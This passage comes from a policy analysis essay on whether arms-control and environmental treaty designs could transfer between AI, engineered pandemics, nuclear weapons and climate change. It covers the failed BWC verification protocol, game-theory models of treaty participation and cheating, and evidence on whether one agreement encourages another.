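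On secrecy, the supporters could cite Britain's trial challenge inspections, held at its own government sites to prepare for the chemical treaty. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access, provided the hosts prepared carefully. That weakens the objection about biodefence, but it is less help to a drug company, which worries about competitors and may not know which detail would be useful to them.

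Supporters also warned that abandoning the protocol would weaken the ban itself. Mahley disagreed. Their claim is hard to test because the ban had already failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, but they didn't, and the convention still has no inspectorate. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) found the harshest criticism in the statements of Cuba and Iran, while the European Union, Russia and many others expressed disappointment. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether, and delegates suspended that month's review conference on its last day (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, a commentary from the period, describes the American alternative as mostly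 old ideas for voluntary national measures.

### How much of the failure was technical

The most direct problem with applying the nuclear method to biological weapons is that living material reproduces. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. A government could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from one hidden vial, so inspectors would learn very little from a balanced account of what it holds. For the same reason, the chemical treaty's limit of 200 tonnes has no useful biological equivalent.

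Timing is also a bigger problem for biological inspections. If a biological treaty copied the rules for challenge inspections, a suspect could have three and a half days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, which is ample time to sterilise a fermenter. Finding the fermenter would prove little either, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or anthrax. Better drafting could have shortened the delay, but it couldn't have solved this dual-use problem.

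The disputes over export controls, ratification and biodefence were political and might have made the talks fail even without Mahley's speech. One delegation had asked for the text to drop all references to protecting confidential business information, a change no American administration was likely to accept.

It took both technical and political problems to stop the protocol. The technical problems limited what inspectors could find, but European governments with large drug industries of their own knew this and were still willing to go ahead. The American government decided that the benefits of such limited inspections did not justify the drawbacks. With different politics in Washington, the protocol would quite possibly have been adopted, and it might have deterred some careless violators, but nothing in the record suggests that it would have exposed another program like Biopreparat.

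A successful AI treaty could change the politics of inspecting for biological weapons, perhaps a great deal, but it would not make a vial of bacteria easier to find. Advanced chips are much more like enriched uranium than bacteria, because an owner cannot grow new ones overnight. The draft AI treaty's register of chips depends on this difference, so it is not a template for tracking bacteria.

### What comparisons of security agreements add

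Wasil and colleagues examine five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating export controls. They describe the purpose, powers and decision-making of each, and a case of non-compliance. They conclude that verification is essential and contrast the arrangements that have inspection systems with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

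The conclusion is sensible, but five cases can't establish it. The biological treaty lacks inspections partly because biology is hard to inspect, and the same difficulty would make cheating easier under any treaty. The cases also show how much inspectors rely on informants. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed violations afterwards. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme. Both examples strengthen the argument for reusing the draft AI treaty's clause on whistleblowers.

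Another of their lessons is that treaties attract members by sharing benefits. The nuclear and chemical agreements succeeded partly because the IAEA helps members with civilian nuclear power and the OPCW helps them with peaceful chemistry. In the biological talks, benefit-sharing helped to defeat the agreement. Some delegations demanded access to technology in return for accepting inspections, and Mahley replied that the convention was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty.

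Their cases also suggest trouble for a small council that works by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The START treaties had only two parties, which made agreement easier. But when relations collapsed over Ukraine, Russia stopped the inspections, and there was no other member to continue them. The two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be vulnerable to both problems.

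In a study for a research project at Uppsala University, Josephine Schwab asks whether nuclear agreements follow a distinct design and, if so, whether that design could transfer to AI. She concentrates on trigger mechanisms, the conditions that set a treaty's procedures in motion, such as a request for a challenge inspection. She compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963 that at least one of Russia, the United States and China has signed.

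A feature found only in nuclear treaties may depend on something peculiar to nuclear weapons, so it helps to check whether chemical and biological agreements share it. But these agreements provide limited evidence, because there are few of them and the founders of the main chemical inspectorate deliberately followed the nuclear one. A resemblance between the two inspectorates could therefore come from copying rather than from any similarity between the problems.

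Schwab also describes AI as lacking adequate physical inspectability, which is fair for what chips compute but much less so for the chips themselves.

### Antarctica, outer space and the seabed

Schwab's starting date of 1963 leaves out the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the first in the most successful series of copied treaties in arms control. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep Antarctica free of military activity and nuclear explosions. Negotiators reused the idea, and some of the wording, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Antarctic Treaty forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids them on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Both allow soldiers to help with scientific research. The Outer Space Treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1971 the Seabed Treaty banned them from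 the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles.

Inspection rights became weaker as later treaties copied them. Under the Antarctic Treaty, observers can enter any station at any time. Under the Outer Space Treaty, visitors to a base on the Moon would have to give reasonable notice, and their right to visit would depend on reciprocity. That treaty does not provide for inspecting satellites. On the seabed, states can watch one another's activities from outside, but they must consult and cooperate before anyone inspects an object.

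These treaties succeeded in large part because the superpowers gave up little by joining them. Neither needed a missile base in Antarctica, and each kept the weapons it cared about. The space treaty does not ban long-range missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets, and the seabed treaty does not cover submarines that carry missiles. The Soviet Union developed a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, which it could argue the space treaty did not forbid.

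Still, the bans had some value because they came early. Military planners in the 1960s considered putting bombs in orbit, and it is easier to forbid a weapon before anyone has built factories, commands and careers around it. An AI treaty would come much later in the technology's development, after companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars. The Antarctic series is therefore a better guide to banning something nobody has deployed than to limiting something governments already depend on.

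Countries may now be giving up more by keeping the space ban. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon that could destroy many satellites at once. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Since the treaty gives nobody a right to inspect satellites, other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence to learn whether one carried a nuclear weapon.

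## When a treaty design fits a new problem

The ozone treaty's design worked much better for refrigerants than for carbon, and nuclear-style inspection carried over to chemicals but not to bacteria. Any two problems resemble each other in some way, so it isn't enough to say that a design transfers when the new problem resembles the old one. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, help show which resemblances matter. One is about who joins a treaty, and the other is about whether members cheat.

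### Five kinds of global public good

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that no country can keep others from benefiting and that one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Countries can therefore free ride on each other's efforts. In his chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), published by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argues that global public goods differ too much for any "off-the-shelf cures". His book *Why Cooperate?* sorts them into five types, and AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, applies these types to superintelligence.

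A single-best-effort good is one that a single country can provide for everybody, such as deflecting an asteroid. A large country may find the job worth doing alone, so these goods are relatively easy to get. A weakest-link good depends on the country that does least. Smallpox eradication was one, because a single infected country could have reinfected the rest. By Barrett's account, eradication nearly failed even though it cost about $100 million more than keeping the disease under control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

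Combined effort is needed when the result depends on the total of what everyone does, as with cutting emissions. Mutual restraint means countries must not do something, such as test nuclear weapons. Coordination means they must all do the same thing, as pilots and air traffic controllers do when they speak English. Coordination needs little enforcement, because a country that ignores the common standard mostly hurts itself. Barrett considers enforcement hard for combined effort and mutual restraint, and usually for weakest links too.

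| Type | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Research on making AI safe | Inventing a vaccine | – | Cooling the planet artificially |
| Weakest link | Stopping every project that could escape control | Defence against bioterrorism | Securing nuclear materials | – |
| Combined effort | – | – | – | Cutting emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Not racing to superintelligence | Not making biological weapons | Not using, testing or spreading the weapons | – |
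| Coordination | Shared testing standards | Common rules for reporting outbreaks | – | A common way of counting emissions |

Most of these entries follow Barrett or AI Impacts. The coordination row and the weakest-link entry for AI go beyond both, and the latter is right only if one escaped superintelligence could kill everyone. In that case, restraint by 95 percent of developers would provide very little protection, whereas a 95 percent cut in emissions would achieve most of what a climate treaty is for. An AI treaty therefore has a reason for intrusive inspection and threats of force that a carbon treaty lacks. Negotiators who copied those parts into a carbon treaty would face strong political opposition and gain little.

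The scheme also has a limit. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover things many people don't want, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. Nuclear disarmament has the same problem, because governments with nuclear weapons mostly believe the weapons keep them safe and so don't see disarmament as a benefit they are failing to supply.

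### Who joins

Suppose there are N identical states. A state that restrains itself loses an amount c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If b is less than c but N times b is more than c, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do, but all of them are better off if everyone shows restraint than if no one does.

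Barrett has applied this kind of model to treaties since *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). The version here simplifies the one in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). States first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone and never restrains itself. If k members restrain themselves, each gains kb and loses c, so restraint is worthwhile only if k is at least c/b.

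The smallest whole number at or above c/b is therefore the critical size, and the treaty is self-enforcing only at that size. If a member leaves a treaty of exactly that size, the others abandon restraint because too few remain to make it worthwhile, and the leaver loses whatever it was gaining from the treaty. In a larger treaty, a member leaves because it knows the others will continue their restraint. Outsiders don't join a treaty that has reached the critical size, because each would give up c for an extra benefit of only b.

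With two decisive states and c = 1.5b, the critical size is two, so both join. Each receives 2b and gives up 1.5b, for a net gain of 0.5b. If either left, the other would be giving up 1.5b for a benefit of b, so it would stop and both would get nothing.

Now take ten states with c = 3b. The critical size is three. Each member receives 3b and pays 3b, while the seven outsiders receive 3b and pay nothing. The ten states together gain 21b, compared with 70b if all of them had restrained themselves. (Three members only break even, and Barrett assumes that states in that position don't bother. On his assumption the answer is four members and a total gain of 28b.)

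A large number of states does not by itself prevent cooperation. If restraint cost 9.5b, it would be worthwhile only if all ten states joined, and all ten would, but each would gain only 0.5b. Barrett proves more generally that a treaty can keep every state cooperating only when the world gains little from it, a result he finds depressing. He also finds that two states can always sustain cooperation in this model, but that even three may be too many.

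An AI treaty that depended on the United States and China would be the easiest case in the model. Its success would be fairly weak evidence that deep cooperation is possible on carbon emissions, where many more governments have to pay.

### When a state fears its own project

If b exceeds c, however, a state gains by restraining itself even if no other state does. Every state therefore restrains itself, and a treaty only records what they would do anyway. AI might be such a case if, as Scher argues, an escaped superintelligence would also kill the people who built it.

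*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their choice depends mainly on how bad they think a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. Both pause if they think it bad enough, and both race if they worry much less, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both pausing and both racing may be stable outcomes, because each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. The leader may also pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

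*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gets a similar range of results from a simpler game about AI systems that build better AI systems. It varies only the risk that each player's project creates. At 1/4, going ahead is good for everyone; at 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; and at 3/2, going ahead is bad even for the player who does it. These results fit the participation model if c, the gain a player gives up by stopping, is 1 and b is the risk.

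In the most interesting version, a second project adds no risk, because one reckless project is enough to endanger everyone. Suppose a state gains 1 by building, and each state loses 1.5 whether one or both build. If neither builds, both get zero. If only one builds, it ends up at −0.5 and the other at −1.5. If both build, both end up at −0.5. Each state therefore wants to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

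The example also shows how effective a treaty would have to be. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. On those figures, building is the smaller danger. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would make holding back the safer choice, even though some chance of cheating would remain.

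Fear of a catastrophe is good at keeping states to a treaty only if they know roughly where the danger lies. Barrett (2013) showed in theory that treaties can easily coordinate states to avoid crossing a known threshold for catastrophe when avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when the threshold is uncertain. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave them money to buy poker chips for a common pool. If a group bought too few, each member lost €15.

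When the students knew that the pool needed exactly 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached the target. When they knew only that the target lay between 145 and 155, four groups contributed enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of it. When the range was 140 to 160, all ten groups failed, even though the average target was still 150 and the range was still narrow by the standards of climate science. The sharp change came where the theory had predicted it, although students playing for a few euros may not behave as governments would.

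Nobody knows which AI system would be the first to escape control, so governments facing AI risk look more like the groups that failed. A compute threshold gives inspectors a precise legal line, but a government that believes the danger lies far beyond that line has little fear of crossing it. Uncertainty about where disaster begins therefore makes racing more attractive, although Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable can help by making racing less attractive.

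### Making it costly to stay out

A treaty can also change the payoffs by penalising outsiders. In the ten-state example, joining costs a state 3b and adds b to its benefits, so it is 2b better off outside. If members can impose a trade penalty of at least 2b on every outsider, all ten join and each gains 7b.

As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the threat has to be credible. In work published by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett explains that this gets harder in large groups because a heavier punishment usually does more harm to the states that impose it, which makes the threat less believable.

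The effect of a trade penalty also depends on the number of members. Suppose an outsider loses 0.25b for each member that refuses to trade with it. With eight members, the penalty reaches 2b and the last two countries join. With three, it is only 0.75b and no one else joins, so the treaty needs some other way of getting to eight. As Anomaly notes, the Montreal Protocol's trade ban helped it past that point because the ban applied once a quorum of countries had joined. *Earth stewardship* describes William Nordhaus's similar proposal for climate, in which members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not have.

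An AI treaty might not need eight members. If all the countries that design and make advanced chips joined, their refusal to sell chips to outsiders would hurt those outsiders from the first day. Countries negotiating over carbon emissions have no similarly concentrated supply to withhold.

### Whether cheating pays

The participation model assumes that each country can see what the others are doing. Barrett concludes from it that deterring free riders is the hard part, and that compliance then follows without further measures. The assumption is reasonable for a country that openly stays out of a climate treaty, but it fails for a secret weapons laboratory, which needs a different model.

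Suppose a treaty member that cheats gains g if it goes undetected and loses L if it is caught, and that the chance of detection is p. Its expected gain is (1 − p)g and its expected loss is pL. Complying is the better choice when the expected loss is larger, which means p must exceed g/(g + L). If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating (L = 4g), inspectors need a better than 20 percent chance of detecting it. If their chance is only 2 percent, L must exceed 49g.

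Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from perfect, as long as the penalty is large. But real penalties are often small, as Syria's case showed, and it is hard to think of a punishment for the United States or China that would be 49 times as large as the gain from a decisive military lead.

Weak inspection can be enough when a project takes many years, because inspectors get many chances to find it. Suppose a project brings its owner nothing until it is finished, and inspectors have an independent 2 percent chance of finding it each year. Over twelve years, their chance of finding it is about 21.5 percent, which is enough if L = 4g. If the project takes one year, the chance is only 2 percent. Making the material for a bomb has usually taken years, but growing a pathogen can take days, so inspectors may get no second chance to find it.

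*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat picks the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so a system's chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors have a 60 percent chance of finding hidden chips but a 5 percent chance of finding forbidden research, a state that could use either route faces about a 5 percent chance of being caught, not the average of the two. L then has to exceed 19g, and more cameras in the data centres wouldn't change that. A later treaty that copied only the strongest part of an AI inspection system might not deter cheating at all.

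The quantities g and L also depend on each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is more stable if the first state to break it gains only a small lead, and if its collapse would bring back a large risk. Other members can keep the lead small if they detect the breach early enough to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long an agreement to pause AI development can last. In its example, the leading country and a rival six months behind it both pause, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a rival that cheated would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader paused. After two years it would need 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. The shorter the warning, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months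 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works.

These dates come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, though the mechanism is convincing. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that inspection also puts a country's security at risk, because the openness that reassures a rival can expose the country's secrets. They think this is why arms control is so rare.

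### What both models leave out

Real states are unequal, which can help or hurt a treaty. It can help because a country with a great deal to gain can pay others to join, as rich countries did through the ozone fund. But when Roussel and colleagues let one state lead, they found cases in which the leader wanted to pause and the laggard did not. A treaty that suits two evenly matched powers may therefore fail when one is well ahead.

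States also act on what they believe, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of superintelligence is rising, and cite open letters from experts and polls of the public. These are weak evidence of what the few officials in Washington and Beijing who would make the decision believe. Beliefs also affect whether inspection deters cheating. A state that underestimates p will cheat against its own interest, while overestimating p will lead it to comply even when it would gain by cheating.

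Finally, both models are about governments. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Governments can regulate companies, so this complicates the models more than it refutes them. Terrorists are a more serious problem for the models. A group with no territory, no trade and no wish to survive has very little to lose, so no feasible p will deter it. A treaty has to keep the means to do harm out of such groups' reach, which makes a chokepoint much more valuable.

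### A checklist

The models and the earlier treaties suggest seven things to check before moving a design from one danger to another.

- Chokepoint: does the danger depend on a scarce input that somebody can count or withhold?
- Decisive actors: how many states have to restrain themselves before restraint is worthwhile?
- Detectability: how likely are outsiders to notice a violation, and how soon?
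- Cost of restraint: what does a state give up? This is c in the participation model.
- Substitutes: can it get most of the same benefit in a safer way? Good substitutes lower c.
- Harm to the violator: does a violation endanger the state that commits it?
- Speed of technical change: how quickly will thresholds and inspection methods go out of date?

The chokepoint is the hardest item to score for AI because experts disagree about whether there is one. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because it is essentially software. Klyman and Piliero reply, in effect, that training an advanced model takes chips just as building a bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies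 and safety in artificial intelligence*, also thinks governments could track chips much as they track uranium, but warns that AI is easy to replicate once developed.

They are mostly talking about different stages. Controlling chips can limit who builds a model, but it does much less to limit who copies one, since anyone can copy the finished file. Even Klyman and Piliero think it is nearly impossible to stop a released model from spreading. AI therefore scores well here only if a treaty acts before training.

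Violations are also harder to detect in models than in hardware. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that reveals whether a system is dangerous and that experts on both sides would accept.

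Countries trying to limit climate change have better substitutes for fossil fuels than they did in the Kyoto years. Solar and wind power have become far cheaper, although steelmakers and airlines still have few good options.

In the table, "good" means the condition favours a treaty with checkable limits. The scores are judgments, and several would change depending on exactly which activity a treaty covered.

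| Condition | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Good before training: few companies make advanced chips. Poor once a model is released | Poor: microbes reproduce, and the equipment is common | Good: bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Poor: people burn fuel almost everywhere |
| Decisive actors | Good for now: two states lead | Poor: many laboratories have the skills | Good: nine states have the weapons, and two have most of them | Mixed: a few large emitters matter most, but the rest add up |
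| Detectability | Mixed: large data centres are visible, but research and small clusters are not | Poor: a small, ordinary laboratory is enough | Good for making material, mixed for stored warheads | Good: fuel use leaves commercial records |
| Cost of restraint | Poor: states would give up money and military strength | Good for weapons, mixed for research with medical uses | Poor for states that rely on the weapons, good for most others | Poor, but improving |
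| Substitutes | Mixed: existing and narrow AI provide some of the benefits | Good for weapons, mixed for research | Mixed: allies and conventional forces replace some of the protection | Mixed: good for electricity, poor for some industries |
| Harm to the violator | Mixed: extreme if control fails, but governments may not believe it | Mixed: a contagious germ can come back, but anthrax rarely spreads between people | Mixed: using the weapons invites retaliation, but owning them does not | Poor: each emitter bears a small share of the damage |
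| Speed of technical change | Poor: the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year | Poor: dangerous methods keep getting cheaper | Good: the basic materials have not changed since 1945 | Good: change is slower and mostly lowers the cost of restraint |

One poor score can outweigh several good ones, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. States lose little by giving up biological weapons and can easily replace them, but that does not help inspectors find a hidden stock.

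How well part of an AI treaty would work as a template for another risk depends more on how closely the two risks' scores match than on the scores themselves, and only the rows that part relies on matter. A chip register relies on the chokepoint and detectability rows, where AI is closest to nuclear weapons, a field that already has its own accounting system. A procedure for changing technical limits quickly relies on the last row, where AI is closest to engineered pandemics.

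## Whether one agreement makes the next more likely

The fifth premise of the claim is that one agreement could make the next more likely through experience, trust or example. If so, an AI treaty might help with other risks even if nobody copied anything from it.

People who believe that one agreement makes the next more likely usually point to the series of American-Soviet nuclear agreements. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting the number of missile launchers. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that SALT built trust between the superpowers and helped bring about later treaties that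 cut their arsenals. The order of events is consistent with that account, but also with other explanations.

### Practice and standing arrangements

In a Hoover Institution essay that draws on his experience of the test ban talks, James Goodby credits the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small federal agency founded in 1961, with a unique role in the talks. An official history of the agency from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) shows that in 1968 it was working on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a wider test ban and the effort to start missile talks. Its staff could therefore use what they learned in one negotiation in the next.

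According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the interim agreement also obliged the two sides to keep negotiating, and talks on a successor began six months after the signing. A standing commission gave officials somewhere to raise problems. An AI treaty could easily include a similar promise to begin talks on, say, AI models that design pathogens. But that promise wouldn't guarantee an agreement. SALT I's successor, SALT II, took until 1979, and the United States never ratified it.

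Existing agreements may also affect the form of a new one. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that theories of treaty design overlook the agreements that prospective partners already have with each other. If governments choose terms deliberately, terms that worked before should influence the next agreement. For example, if Washington and Beijing had a good procedure for handling accusations about data centres, they would probably start from it when discussing laboratories. This argument concerns only the form of a new agreement and doesn't explain why a government that doesn't want one would change its mind.

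All the American examples come from arms control, where the same specialists could move from limits on tests to limits on missiles. People who had worked on an AI treaty would know about chips, so they would need biologists for most of a pandemic negotiation. They could still bring some general knowledge, such as which Chinese ministries have to approve a text. Governments can also lose this experience. In 1999 the United States abolished its arms control agency and moved the work into the State Department.

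### Whether a rival keeps its word

Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, tested whether past agreements make new ones more likely. He treated 1,709 two-party agreements from the Second World War to 1980 as links in a network. They covered commodity trade, military cooperation short of an alliance, science and fisheries. He asked whether two states were more likely to sign an agreement if both had recently signed one with the same third state. He simulated governments choosing partners one at a time and adjusted the model until its networks resembled the real ones. The model also accounted for distance, trade, alliances, wealth, military power and type of government.

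Each extra partner that two states shared made one about 73 percent more likely to propose an agreement to the other. The increase was 76 percent for military agreements alone and nearly 300 percent for fisheries agreements. Having more agreements raised the likelihood much less, by about 5 percent each.

Kinne's main explanation is that agreements give other states information about the signatories. If a state has signed with one of your partners, you know that partner judged it reliable, and you can see which terms it will accept. In his example, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed cultural and scientific exchanges in 1955 but did not reach an agreement, because neither trusted the other and they disagreed about how specific the terms should be. The Soviet Union then signed exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain, and in 1958 it signed one with the United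 States.

Another of his cases is less encouraging. Around 2000, Japan's new fisheries agreements with South Korea and China pushed Chinese boats into Korean waters, where they soon caught more than the Korean fleet. South Korea demanded faster talks with China, and their agreement took effect in 2001. Japan's agreements led to this one by creating a new problem. An AI treaty might do the same if limits on general-purpose models pushed developers into biological design, which governments would then have to regulate.

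But Kinne's result is about shared partners, and most of the agreements he studied were routine. For an AI treaty, the question is whether two governments that agree in one field become more likely to agree in another. *Bilateral treaty networks* (Kinne and Peinhardt, 2024) comes closer to testing this. It follows two kinds of agreement from 1990 to 2010: investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, and defence cooperation agreements, which cover matters such as joint exercises and arms purchases. An investment treaty made a defence agreement between the same two countries about 95 percent more likely, but a defence agreement made an investment treaty about 21 percent less likely.

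They had expected both effects to be positive. Their explanation is that governments want different things from the two kinds of agreement. Rich countries use investment treaties to get favourable terms from weaker partners, and a country with military partners is harder to pressure. Rich countries sign defence agreements with countries they regard as peers. If this is right, an AI treaty might not help in every other field, because the effect would depend on what Washington and Beijing wanted from the next agreement.

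Neither study is about rivals giving up something they consider decisive, so SALT I remains the better comparison. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and similar methods, which required little trust and produced a record of compliance. When the interim agreement was about to expire in 1977, the two governments separately announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor.

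During those same years, however, the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, breaching the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale while broadly keeping another treaty. American satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see what was growing in a fermenter. A Chinese or American record of honesty about chips would therefore be weak evidence of honesty about pathogens. It would be better evidence of honesty about warheads, provided inspectors could check those too.

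### What a precedent does for ambition

People writing about AI already use nuclear history as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Hatz finds that they use the analogy in three ways that don't depend on close similarity between the two technologies, although critics often object that the technologies are too different for such lessons.

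Some writers have adapted the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Nuclear history also contains warnings for AI governance. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Proposals that lock in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that nobody should put off work on AI safety in the belief that secrecy will leave time for it later.

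The third use is to make drastic ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people in several governments discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology. Writers cite those discussions when they propose an international monopoly on computing power, an idea that might otherwise sound absurd.

An AI treaty could supply concepts, warnings and ambition to people working on pandemics in much the same way. But Hatz selected works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that they contain some. The review also covers what researchers write and doesn't measure whether any government moved closer to an agreement. Eighty years of nuclear precedent have not yet produced an AI treaty. And the Baruch Plan widened the range of ideas people will discuss even though it failed, which reduces how much an AI treaty's success would add.

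People also simplify precedents when they retell them. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rejects the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Creating the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If an AI treaty worked, people would probably tell a similarly neat story about it.

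The public may relax after an agreement. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, examined the long decline in American activism against nuclear weapons that began in 1963, the year of the test ban. Gallup figures in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* show public concern falling from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1964. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing during those years. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says the test ban and better relations with Moscow convinced many people that the era of nuclear crisis was over, though it also blames exhaustion among activists. Two polls five years apart can't show how much the treaty contributed.

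Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I both came during this quiet period. Leaders evidently didn't need a mass movement to keep negotiating, so public enthusiasm may matter less than people hoping for a demonstration effect assume.

### A thaw could cause both treaties

If relations between the United States and China improved a great deal, the two countries might sign an AI treaty and then a nuclear one because of that improvement, even if the AI treaty did nothing to make the nuclear one more likely.

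An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the chance of a thaw is 50 percent. In a thaw, the two governments have a 60 percent chance of signing an AI treaty and, independently, a 50 percent chance of signing a later nuclear one. Without a thaw, each chance is 10 percent. The AI treaty has no effect on the nuclear treaty in this example, yet the nuclear treaty is about twice as likely to follow in cases with an AI treaty (44 percent) as in cases without one (22 percent). The gap disappears if we compare only cases in which a thaw occurred.

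The nuclear sequence has plenty of candidates for a common cause.

| Agreement | What else had changed |
|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The superpowers had settled a dispute over sharing nuclear weapons within NATO |
| SALT I, 1972 | The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear missiles |
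| SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified | Relations were getting worse, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987, and START I, 1991 | Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow in 1985 |

On the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the broadcaster Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, attributed both the treaty and the coming missile talks to the Soviet Union's new strength. He thought its generals would not have accepted either while they were far behind. The events of 1963 came even closer together. Russia Matters, a website on relations with Russia, recounts how the hotline and the test ban followed within weeks of a conciliatory speech by President John F. Kennedy. Both sides then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, without negotiating them in detail. A general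 improvement in relations explains these events at least as well as any effect of the hotline on the test ban.

Letters from 1968 show a direct link between two agreements. According to the Office of the Historian's *271. Editorial Note*, President Lyndon Johnson suggested to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they announce missile talks on July 1, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty would open for signature. Kosygin agreed. The treaty gave them a good occasion, but the United States had wanted talks before then and had proposed limits on missile defences in 1966 and 1967.

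That August, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of a planned announcement of formal talks and a summit, according to another Office of the Historian account. The new treaty did not protect the talks from this crisis in Europe, and they did not begin until November 1969, more than 16 months after Johnson's earlier announcement.

A treaty's effect is hard to establish even within its own field. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Only five more countries built them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but how much the treaty contributed to this is debatable.

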